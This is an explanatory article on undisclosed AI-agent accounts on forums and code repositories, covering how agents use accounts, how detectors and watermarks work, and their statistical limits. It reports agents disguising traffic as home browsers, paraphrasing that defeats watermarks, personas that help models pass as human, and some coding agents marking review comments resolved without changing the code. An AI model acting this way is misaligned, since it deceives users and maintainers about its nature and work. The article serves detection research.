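# Undisclosed AI accounts on social platforms and code repositories

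## What an undisclosed AI account is

An undisclosed AI account is a website account whose posts or code an AI produces, with no notice of this in its profile or messages. It might pass for a regular on a gardening forum, or for a newcomer who sends corrections to a free software project. A program could run such an account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products, all publicly available by the end of 2025, that can carry out tasks on a computer with little human oversight. Whether anyone would know that an account is run by a program depends on who is looking and which records they hold.

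Three claims about an account's activity each need their own evidence: that an AI produced the content, that no human approved the act, and that the people on the platform did not know an AI was involved. A moderator who proves that a language model wrote a comment has not shown that it was posted without a person reading it first, or that other members thought a person wrote it.

### How an agent uses an account

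A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an AI agent when a person or organisation connects it to tools, such as a browser, a command line or an account, and gives it a goal that takes many steps to reach. That person or organisation is the agent's operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a compatible definition of an agent as a software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. Staufer and colleagues used stricter criteria for their index, requiring that a product be able to change things on a computer, choose among its tools and make at least three tool calls without help. This excludes chatbots that only converse.

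An account is a name under which a platform records activity, together with the credentials needed to use it. The platform checks the password or access token but usually not who or what is using it, so a person and an AI agent can take turns on the same account.

Suppose an operator wants an agent to answer questions about tomato blight on the gardening forum. The software around the model fetches the forum's front page and gives the model its text or a screenshot, along with the goal and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action, such as opening the third thread. The software carries out the action either by clicking and typing in a browser, as a person would, or by sending a structured request to the forum's programming interface, which many platforms provide for other software. The forum returns a new page, which the software passes to the model to repeat the cycle. After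 a few rounds, the model outputs a draft reply and an instruction to post it. Calling any of this "deciding" is shorthand for computation, as Staufer and colleagues note about their own wording, and doesn't imply that the software has intentions.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks of judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forum comment or a two-line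 code fix takes a person minutes, far less than the research assignments in OpenAI's estimate. Neither set of results directly shows whether an agent can keep up one consistent character for months.

### What downloading, commenting and contributing code leave behind

An agent reveals the least about itself when it only downloads material. Anyone can read most forum threads or copy a public software project without logging in. The visit leaves only an entry in the server's log, which records the time, the network address, the file and the User-Agent string, a short text naming the visiting software. The visitor supplies this string, so it is reliable only if the site can check it. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 7 of the 30 products in the index publish stable strings and address ranges that allow such a check. Another 6 products explicitly use strings like those of the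 Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits resemble a person's. Other users of the site can't see any of these visits because they have no access to the log.

A comment is public and shows its text, the time it was posted and the account name. Other members can compare it with the account's earlier comments, or reply with a question and see how the account responds. Five hundred comments give them much more evidence than a single two-sentence comment, which offers little.

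Contributing code exposes the most. Take an invented project, Tidetable, a small program that prints tide times for harbours. Its files and the history of every change to them form a repository, which anyone can read on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An account called kestrel44 finds that the times are an hour out in summer. It copies the repository, corrects two lines and saves the correction as a commit, a recorded change with an author name and a short message. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal that Tidetable adopt the change. Automated tests run. Ruth, the maintainer who decides which changes to accept, asks whether the fix also works for harbours in countries that never change their clocks. It doesn't, so kestrel44 adds a second commit. Ruth then merges (accepts) the pull request, and the correction becomes part of the program that everybody downloads.

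No step in that sequence requires kestrel44 to be a person, but the steps leave a detailed record. A pull request's page shows the description, comments and reviews with a timeline, commits, automated test results, and a comparison of the old and new code on which reviewers can comment line by line (GitHub, *About pull requests*). In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) extracted 53 measurable features from such records, including commit message length, the use of bullet points and the hour of submission.

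In a review, unlike in a log entry, a person answers back. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports on the experience of Nicholas Tindle, founding AI engineer at AutoGPT, an open-source AI project. When he gave the interview, the project had around 150 pull requests waiting, and agents had written a large share of them. According to the article, some agents mark every review comment as resolved without changing the code, which becomes visible only when someone has left comments.

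### How much a human does

An agent is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a human approving each action. At one end of the range, a person asks a chatbot for a reply and pastes it into the forum, so no agent touches the account. Further along, an agent drafts each post and its operator reads and publishes it. At the far end, the operator sets a goal and lets the agent run, perhaps checking its log later.

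Feng and colleagues divide this range into five levels according to what the user does. They use "operator" only for a user who stays in charge throughout, whereas the word usually means whoever set the agent running. The table lists their levels, with an invented forum account as an example of each.

| Level and role of the user | What the user does | A forum account at this level |
|---|---|---|
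| 1. Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user writes the post and asks the agent for a better second sentence |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user answers some threads and the agent drafts answers to others |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and carries out the work | The agent asks which topics and what tone the user prefers, then posts |
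| 4. Approver | Steps in for obstacles and consequential actions | The agent posts freely and comes back only when a login screen blocks it |
| 5. Observer | Watches the log and can switch the agent off | The agent posts, replies and changes its approach, and the user cannot steer it |

At level 4, an approver signs off only on what the agent brings up, not on every post. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at that level. A recorded approval is therefore weaker evidence of human control than the title "approver" suggests.

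They also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, while a crude one may run unattended all night. So we cannot work out how many accounts post without supervision from OpenAI's percentages or from a product's name. Staufer and colleagues found that autonomy varies considerably within single products, and that many business agents need a person to set them up but then start work on their own when, for example, an email arrives.

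Researchers disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, repeats an earlier paper's statement that they are not yet in operation, whereas Staufer and colleagues place some browser agents and deployed business agents as high as level 5. The disagreement is probably about what "autonomy" means. In their index, Staufer and colleagues use the word to mean only that software runs with no human in the loop, without claiming that it has a will of its own. That sense is enough for forum accounts, because software can post unchecked replies without one.

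A reader can seldom tell where on this range a post belongs. The advice about tomato blight reads the same whether or not a person reviewed it.

### Disclosure is a separate matter

An undisclosed AI account can have a person behind it. Ghaleb observes that pull requests from autonomous coding agents often carry an explicit label, while developers also have agents write code and then submit it under their own names. In the second case, the maintainer does not learn where the code came from, even though a person is involved throughout. Projects that require contributors to declare AI-generated code can enforce that requirement only if they can recognise such code.

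A person can also direct the work and be open about it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, opens with a note on AI use. According to the note, an AI wrote practically all the code for the analysis and also wrote the documentation, which the author then edited. The author wrote the post itself. Readers can see from the note which parts the AI wrote, which they could not learn from a bare "made with AI" label.

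The remaining combination is an agent that runs unattended on an account with no notice anywhere. How easily this happens depends partly on products' default settings. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents in their index, and they conclude that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, either to end users or to third parties. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because they read public documents and wrote to the developers but did not test how the agents behave. Some of the 21 may identify themselves in undocumented ways. Staufer and colleagues also report that makers of business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

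### Hidden from whom, and how well

An AI account can be identifiable to a site but not to its users, or the reverse. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website, and the site can check the signature against a published key. Staufer and colleagues found no other product in the index that does this. A forum that ran the check could identify the agent, but its members would still see an ordinary username unless the forum labeled the account. In the reverse case, a profile may tell readers that the account is a bot while the bot's traffic looks to the server like it comes from someone's home browser.

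The model's developer is a third party that may know something about what an agent is doing. A company that runs both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, can see much of what the agent does and where. Many agents, however, combine one company's model with another company's software and a customer's instructions. In the index's example, HubSpot lets businesses assemble their own agents and may see only part of how they use them. If an operator downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, the developer may see nothing. The forum does not have access to the developer's records, so an account can stay hidden simply because nobody combines what each party knows.

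This is why "undetected" and "undetectable" should be kept separate. An account is undetected if nobody noticed the AI, which may only mean that nobody looked. Ruth, for example, had a two-line fix that worked and no reason to wonder about kestrel44. Calling an account undetectable is a far stronger claim, that nobody could have noticed, and it is incomplete unless we specify an observer and a set of records. A comment that no reader could tell from a person's may still stand out to a platform that receives two hundred others from the same address in an hour. An account may also be detected years later, because its text and code remain on the site and somebody may examine them with better methods.

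Maintainers can also mistake a person for an agent. AutoGPT asks contributors to fill in a form with each pull request, which agents do reliably and people often don't. Tindle says that when a contributor ignores the form, "I know you're probably a person, and I'm going to be kinder." This is a sensible rule for a busy project, but under it a careful person who fills in every box looks like an agent, and a careless agent gets the kindness meant for people. Tindle can't count either mistake unless he learns some other way who sent each pull request.

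## What would count as evidence, and the limits of detection

A moderator of the gardening forum who suspects that an AI agent runs one of its busiest accounts can look for several kinds of evidence. Most kinds are more relevant to some of the three claims about an account than to others. The table roughly rates each kind.

| Observation | An AI produced the content | No human approved the act | People on the platform did not know |
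|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the operator or the model's developer | Strong: the model's output can be compared with the post | Strong if the log records approvals, though a person may have approved elsewhere | None |
| Confession by the operator | Fairly strong, unless the operator gains from the story | Rests on the operator's word | Weak: the operator knows what the account disclosed, not what readers guessed |
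| Leftover model text, such as a stray "As an AI language model" | Strong, except where people write it as a joke | Some: a person who read the draft would probably have deleted it | Some evidence against: readers who saw it had a reason to suspect |
| Timing of posts | Weak: simple scheduled programs also post on time | Fair | None |
| Writing style | Weak to strong, depending on length and method | Almost none | None |
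| Network records | Weak: they point to software, seldom to a language model | Weak | They show at most what the site could have known |
| Replies, complaints and moderators' messages | Weak | None | The only direct evidence |

A profile without an AI notice proves only that the account disclosed nothing there, and other members may still have guessed that it was an AI. A maintainer may have taken an account for an agent from its first commit and merged its fix because it worked. If she never mentioned this, the record would look the same as if she hadn't known. To learn what people believed, investigators have to find what they wrote at the time or ask them.

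Testing whether an AI produced something also requires defining what that means. One member asks a model to correct the grammar of a comment, another accepts its outline and writes every sentence, and a third rewrites a machine draft from top to bottom. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a detector, software that estimates whether a text comes from an AI, reduces each of these cases to a single label. What the label means depends on what the detector's makers counted as "AI" when they trained and tested it. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models reworked the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence under several different instructions. A detector's scores for the results varied widely, and in many cases it rated the reworked paragraph as less likely to be machine-made than Turing's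 own.

### Weighing an observation

An observation supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under a rival one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that support. It is the probability of the observation if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

If agents post 12% of their comments between two and five in the morning and human members post 4% of theirs in those hours, a comment at 3 a.m. has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of an agent. Flawless spelling might appear in 90% of agents' comments and 60% of people's, a ratio of only 1.5. A moderator updates by multiplying the odds before the observation by the ratio. If the odds that an account was an agent were 1 to 199, the 3 a.m. comment raises them to 3 to 199, a probability of about 1.5%.

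The rival explanations have to include a person posing as an AI. This happened on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Posts in which accounts mused about their own consciousness or founded a religion drew worldwide press coverage. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that journalists at 404 Media found a security hole that let people post directly as any agent, and that a researcher traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. An agent might well write about its consciousness, but so might a person promoting a product, so the likelihood ratio of such a post is close to 1, even if it sounds machine-like. Confessions call for the same caution, since an account holder who announces "I was an AI all along" may be telling the truth or may be enjoying the attention.

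A post on Moltbook may be little evidence of an agent's independence, even if a model wrote it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which operators set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that promotes a cryptocurrency may be following instructions in its file. The agent is autonomous in the sense used here because nobody approved that particular post, but the idea came from a person.

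Timing is the main public evidence of whether a human prompted each action. The software that most Moltbook agents use activates them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A value of 0.3 means that the gaps typically differ from the average by about 30%. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human range and the rest in between.

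A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a check, because every agent needed an operator's help to log in again afterwards. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall, which is what we would expect if irregular accounts had attentive people behind them. Timing is still a rough way to classify individual accounts. An agent that wakes on schedule and posts at a random half of its wake-ups would score 0.71 and land in the middle group although nobody prompts it, while a person who posts every day at breakfast would look automated. Li also found no association between timing and promotional or task-like wording. Li thinks the two measures capture different aspects of human involvement, but the result would look the same if one of them did not track it at all.

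Very short gaps between comments are stronger evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines one Moltbook account that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Of the gaps between comments, 48% were shorter than five seconds and 19% were shorter than one second. Some pairs of comments, each over five hundred characters long, were posted within milliseconds of each other. This is very strong evidence against a person typing each comment live, but much weaker evidence against a person who reads twenty drafts and then releases them together.

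*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where software can post paid tasks for people, notes that tasks arriving through the programming interface need not come from an autonomous AI, because people can use access keys themselves. It looks instead for bursts of posts, reused templates, and callback addresses where the marketplace automatically sends results. An account that shows all three is very likely automated, but a script without a language model could leave the same traces. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which covers online markets, uses the phrase "automation-consistent behavior" because that is about as much as timing evidence can support.

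### When AI accounts are rare

A moderator who runs a detector over the whole forum can flag more people than AI agents, even with a good detector, if AI accounts are rare. Suppose the forum has 20,000 accounts and 1 in 200 (the base rate), or 100 accounts, belong to AI agents. The detector flags 90% of the AI accounts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 90 AI accounts and 199 of the 19,900 human accounts. Of the 289 flagged accounts, about 31% are AI.

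The likelihood ratio is a quicker way to get the same answer. An AI account is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a human one (90% against 1%), so a flag raises the odds that an account is AI from 1:199 to 90:199. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that most flagged accounts still belong to people. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI text. If AI wrote 1% of the essays in a class, a flag is correct about 16% of the time, and if it wrote half of them, a flag is correct 95% of the time. A moderator can't work out which of these situations a forum is in from the detector's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI texts.

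Flags are still useful. A moderator who reads the 289 flagged accounts closely will find 90 of the 100 agents without having to read all 20,000 accounts. A low enough false positive rate also nearly removes the problem of false flags. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, and it flagged 2. At that rate, the forum's flags would fall on 90 agents and about 2 people. But each of those pages had at least 500 characters of text, more than many forum comments, and results vary widely between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on human-written academic texts and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The moderator needs to know their own detector's false positive rate on comments like those in the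 forum.

### Ten comments instead of one

An account usually has more than one comment, so weak evidence from each can add up to strong evidence about the account. For example, a moderator might have a detector that flags 60% of AI comments and 5% of human comments. The moderator could run it on ten comments from each account and suspect only accounts with at least four flagged comments.

If the detector's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one comment doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely, the binomial formula applies. It gives an AI account about a 94.5% chance of reaching four flags and a human account about a 0.1% chance. Among 20,000 accounts, 100 of them run by AI agents, the rule catches 94 or 95 agents and about 20 people. Roughly 82% of the suspected accounts are therefore AI, a much higher share than in the previous example, even though this detector is much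 less accurate.

However, a detector's errors on one writer's comments are not independent, because people write in much the same way from one day to the next. Many detectors rely at least partly on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. Machine text tends to be predictable. The prose of a careful person who writes in a second language with a limited stock of phrases is also predictable, and it stays that way in all ten comments. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, seven detectors were tested on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. All seven flagged the same 18 essays. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) also notes that detection errors are not random and are more common in formulaic passages such as literature reviews.

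The number of people wrongly suspected depends on how concentrated the detector's errors are. Suppose its average error rates stay the same, including the 5% false positive rate, but it never flags nine people in ten and flags half of all comments by the tenth. Each writer in that last group then has an 83% chance of reaching four flags in ten. The forum has 1,990 such writers, so the rule now catches about 1,650 people along with the same 94 or 95 agents, and only about 5% of the suspected accounts are AI.

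Misses cluster in the same way. If an agent has a fixed personality and a style that the detector does not recognise, all of its first ten comments may pass, and testing ninety more will add little evidence.

Checking text with a second detector of a different kind may add more evidence than checking further comments. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, one trained on labelled examples and one based on perplexity, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Their false alarms on human text were therefore nearly independent, although their misses on AI text overlapped somewhat. The misses of two detectors from the same company overlapped much more.

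### Estimating a share without identifying anyone

For some purposes nobody needs to know which accounts are AI, only how many there are. The flags in a large sample come from two sources, AI items that the detector catches and human items that it gets wrong:

flag rate = share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives an estimate of the share:

share = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

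Suppose the detector with 90% sensitivity flags 3% of the forum's comments. If its false positive rate is 1%, the estimated share of AI comments is 0.02 ÷ 0.89, or about 2.2%. If the false positive rate is 3%, the estimate is zero, because human comments alone would account for every flag. An error in the sensitivity matters less. If the sensitivity is 60% and the false positive rate is 1%, the estimate rises to 3.4%, still clearly above zero.

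The false positive rate therefore matters most, and the best way to measure it is to run detectors on old text. Almost nobody posted AI comments on a gardening forum in 2019, so any flag on a comment from that year is very probably a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checks its detectors this way on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT came out. It could not measure how many AI essays its detectors missed, because it had no independent data on who had used AI. Recent text is unsuitable for measuring false positives because some of it may contain AI text. For that reason, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) does not count flags on abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as errors.

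Visokay and colleagues applied a much more elaborate version of the formula to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They set one detector to a false positive rate of 1% on standard test texts. On pages from before 2022, the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. The false positives clustered within websites, perhaps because page templates triggered them. So they estimated separate rates by language, page length and type of site, and allowed those rates to drift after 2022. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

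That estimated share is large enough that even a large correction could leave it well above zero. On a forum where AI wrote one comment in 200, a false positive rate that is off by half a percentage point could double the estimate or wipe it out. The estimate also measures text rather than accounts, and it doesn't show whether a person approved the text.

Researchers can estimate the share of AI text in a collection without classifying each item. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a method that learns how often human and AI texts use particular words, then finds the mixture of the two that makes the collection's wording most probable. If AI texts use "crucial" four times as often as people do, a rise in the word across a forum can indicate how much of the text is AI-written, but not which comments are. The method requires the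 people and models being studied to use words about as often as those in the reference texts.

### Why silence proves little

A forum can have many AI accounts even if no one has caught one. Suppose it has 100, each with an independent 1% chance of being exposed within a year by a slip or a curious member. The chance that all 100 stay hidden that year is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A year with no exposures has a probability of 37% if there are 100 such accounts and 100% if there are none. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely at the start of the year should lower their probability that the accounts exist from 50% to about 27% by its end. This modest change would be smaller still if a single operator ran all 100 accounts and one mistake exposed either all of them or none, because a year with no exposures would then have a probability of 99%.

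Finding no AI accounts is stronger evidence of their absence when the search was more thorough. If the forum audited its accounts so thoroughly that each agent had a 5% chance of being exposed, all 100 would go undetected only about 0.6% of the time, and a year without a discovery would be strong evidence that they were not there. But nobody can calculate the chance of exposure from exposed accounts alone, because that requires knowing how many were never exposed. Known cases give a lower bound on the number of AI accounts and probably overrepresent carelessly run ones.

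### What a perfect detector could do

A better detector might have lower error rates than the hypothetical ones above, but there is a limit to how low they can go. Suppose everyone on a forum writes one of two comments. AI accounts write "Thanks!" 60% of the time and "Cheers!" 40% of the time, and people do the reverse. The best rule is to call "Thanks!" AI and "Cheers!" human, and it is wrong 40% of the time. No detector can improve on it, because the comments contain no further information.

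The total variation distance (TV) between two such sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. For "Thanks!" the difference is 60% minus 40%, so TV is 0.2. A TV of 0 means the two sources produce every text equally often, and a TV of 1 means no text could come from both. If human and AI text are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), which is 40% in the example.

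Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this idea to language models. They used a common summary of a detector's performance, the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfection 1. Their theorem is that for any detector at all,

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

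However a moderator sets the threshold, a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, because TV is the largest possible difference between the shares of AI and human texts that any test flags. Adding up the best possible sensitivity over all false positive rates gives the formula, which limits the AUROC to 0.68 when TV is 0.2. The limit at a specific false positive rate is more useful in practice. At a rate of 1%, the same detector could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

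The theorem holds for any two sources, so it implies that AI text is hard to detect only with the further premise that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this premise intuitive but concede that it is hard to analyze precisely, because there are too many possible texts to measure TV directly. In an artificial language of three-word sentences, where they could compute TV exactly, they found that larger neural networks came closer to the original. They also replaced every word or word fragment in web text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with one of five categories, and the distance between the two again fell with model size. But using only five categories discards most of what might distinguish the texts, so this result does not prove that the full texts drew closer. Also, a model that a company has trained to sound like a polite assistant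 is not trained to match the average web page.

### The reply from more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but dispute its application. They give the example of a Twitter account, which can be judged on hundreds of posts instead of one. The total variation distance between hundreds of human posts and hundreds of AI posts is much larger than the distance between one human post and one AI post.

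On the two-comment forum, 100 comments from one source would contain about 60 that read "Thanks!" if an AI wrote them and about 40 if people did. A moderator who draws the line at 50 would be wrong about 2% of the time, instead of 40% with a single comment. In general, the best rule is again the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the whole collection under the two explanations. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, with enough samples, its AUROC can get arbitrarily close to 1 if the two sources differ at all. In their bound, the number of samples grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance between the sources quadruples the amount of text needed. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one. Detection dropped by about 15% when another program had paraphrased the AI texts, but longer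 texts still improved it.

The main version of the result assumes that the samples are independent draws from one human source or one AI source. Comments on a real forum depend on each other. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers this case by dividing text into groups, such as topics, and allowing dependence within each group. Dependence increases the amount of text needed for detection. If all of an account's comments form a single group, the extra amount needed grows with the number of comments, so collecting more may never be enough.

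For accounts, the assumption of a single human source is the harder one to meet. Suppose that Ruth, who is human, writes "Thanks!" in 65% of her comments. A moderator who sees one comment will mistake her for an AI 65% of the time. A moderator who sees a hundred will do so almost every time, because they show that Ruth doesn't write like the average member, and the only other explanation the moderator considers is an AI. More text gives a clearer picture of how one writer writes, but it separates people from machines only if no person writes as the machines do.

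Schnell builds this into the theory by replacing the two sources with two families of sources. Neither human nor AI writing has a single distribution, because a schoolchild, a lawyer and a novelist write differently, and AI text varies with the model, its instructions and later editing. A detector for general use has to separate the closest members of the two families, not their averages. On this view, the two papers from 2023 are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as two sources become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how more evidence can help a detector use whatever difference remains.

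Other theoretical work since then has focused on guarantees that hold under realistic conditions. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) uses a theorem about sequences of dependent words to choose the detector's threshold. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) tests whether a text came from a human or from a mixture of many models, because a moderator rarely knows which model to look for.

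*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) deals with accounts that keep posting. A moderator who checks every new comment and labels an account as AI at the first flag will eventually mislabel every person who keeps posting. With a false positive rate of 1% per comment and independent errors, a person has a 63% chance of a false flag within 100 comments and 99% within 500.

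Chen and Wang's alternative works like a series of bets. The program begins with a stake of 1. For each new comment, it draws a comment from a pool of known human texts, scores both with an existing detector, and bets on the difference between the scores. It flags the account as AI when the stake reaches 20. If the account's comments score like the pool on average, the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the false positive rate is at most 5% however long the program runs. Chen and Wang prove that the stake will eventually reach 20 for an AI account whose average score differs from the pool's.

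The guarantee covers only people whose average score matches the pool's. Ruth's average differs because she often writes "Thanks!", so the test would eventually declare her an AI as surely as it would a real one. Chen and Wang state that the test must assume a different average score means the account is a machine. Comparing Ruth with a pool of her own comments from before 2022 would come closer to satisfying this assumption, but a new account has no such history.

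### Watermarks and other added evidence

The limit depends on how much AI text differs from human text, so a developer can raise it by adding a watermark, which increases the difference. In the best-known scheme, which Sadasivan and colleagues describe, a secret rule uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new word. The model picks mostly green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the rule can detect it by counting the green words.

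If the lists are equally long, a person who doesn't know them will choose a green word about half the time. Eighteen or more green words out of twenty would occur by luck in about one text in 5,000. Over a few paragraphs, the chance of such a high share becomes negligible, so TV is close to 1 and the theorem's upper limit on AUROC is close to perfect. In one test on news articles, the scheme detected 99.8% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%. It helps much less with a six-word comment, since all six words would be green by luck once in 64 times.

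Watermarking also works only if all major models carry a watermark, because an operator who wants to avoid one can otherwise use a model without it. Rewriting also weakens the signal. In passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words), repeated automatic paraphrasing cut detection from 99.3% to 9.7%. Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that outsiders could work out enough of the rule to write text that passed for watermarked. AI text can therefore lack a watermark and human text can carry one, though both take some effort. Because a watermark stays in the text when someone copies it, it is evidence only that a model produced the words, not that the post went up without a person's approval.

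Signed records provide evidence without changing the text itself. One example is the signature that ChatGPT Agent attaches to its requests, and another would be a signed history of a document's drafts. Schnell cautions that a valid signature does not show that the recorded history is true or complete. A missing signature is very weak evidence that a comment came from an AI as long as most human comments are also unsigned.

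A moderator can also question the account. Schnell contrasts a detector, which must work with a finished text, with the interrogator in Turing's imitation game, who chooses each question in light of the last answer. In the terms of the theorem, a well-chosen question increases the TV between a person's replies and an AI's, and a questioner who can adapt does at least as well as one who reads from a fixed list. Ruth did something similar when she asked kestrel44 about harbours that never change their clocks, but her question was about the code, and either a person or an agent might have answered it by adding a second commit. Even if she could have told them apart by the reply, she would have learned only who answered, since the operator could have stepped in to discuss a change that an agent had written.

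## Experiments on recognising AI comments

In an experiment, researchers can know who wrote each text. This knowledge, called the ground truth, lets them count mistakes that a moderator of the gardening forum would never learn about. Such experiments test only the first of the three claims about an account, that an AI produced the content.

### Judges who can ask questions

In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a machine. Both try to pass as the human, and the interrogator decides which one is the person. Random guessing would be correct half the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as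 interrogator and four as the human witness, on a split screen that resembled a messaging app. A round lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 rounds.

The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, because if they could not pick out even ELIZA, their failure to pick out a newer model might only mean that they weren't trying. Two of the models came in two versions. Both versions had some background information and instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, and one also had a persona, a description of a character to play. The table shows the share of rounds in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

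| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
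| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, up from 36% without it. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. How well an AI account passes as human may therefore depend as much on its operator's instructions as on the model.

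Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human 73% of the time, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. They were detecting a real difference but misinterpreting it, so reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen propose that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been given a character to play.

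Interrogators still could not reliably identify the AI when given more time. In the 15-minute version, 205 people played 396 rounds and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and passed as human in 59% of its rounds, only marginally above chance.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute rounds, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited a witness's style of writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), but they were more accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions or something it didn't know. Those who said something strange to the witnesses did best, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Neither age nor familiarity with chatbots consistently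 predicted accuracy. The students did better than the Prolific group against every machine, possibly because they could ask about life on a shared campus. Members of a small gardening forum might have a similar advantage over strangers.

### Judges who can only read

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real Reddit discussions from AI-written ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B wrote replacement discussions of the same length and structure under the same posts. In 1,205 side-by-side comparisons, 203 people identified the human discussion 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were right 66% of the time when the other discussion was by GPT-4o and 56% when it was by Llama 3.

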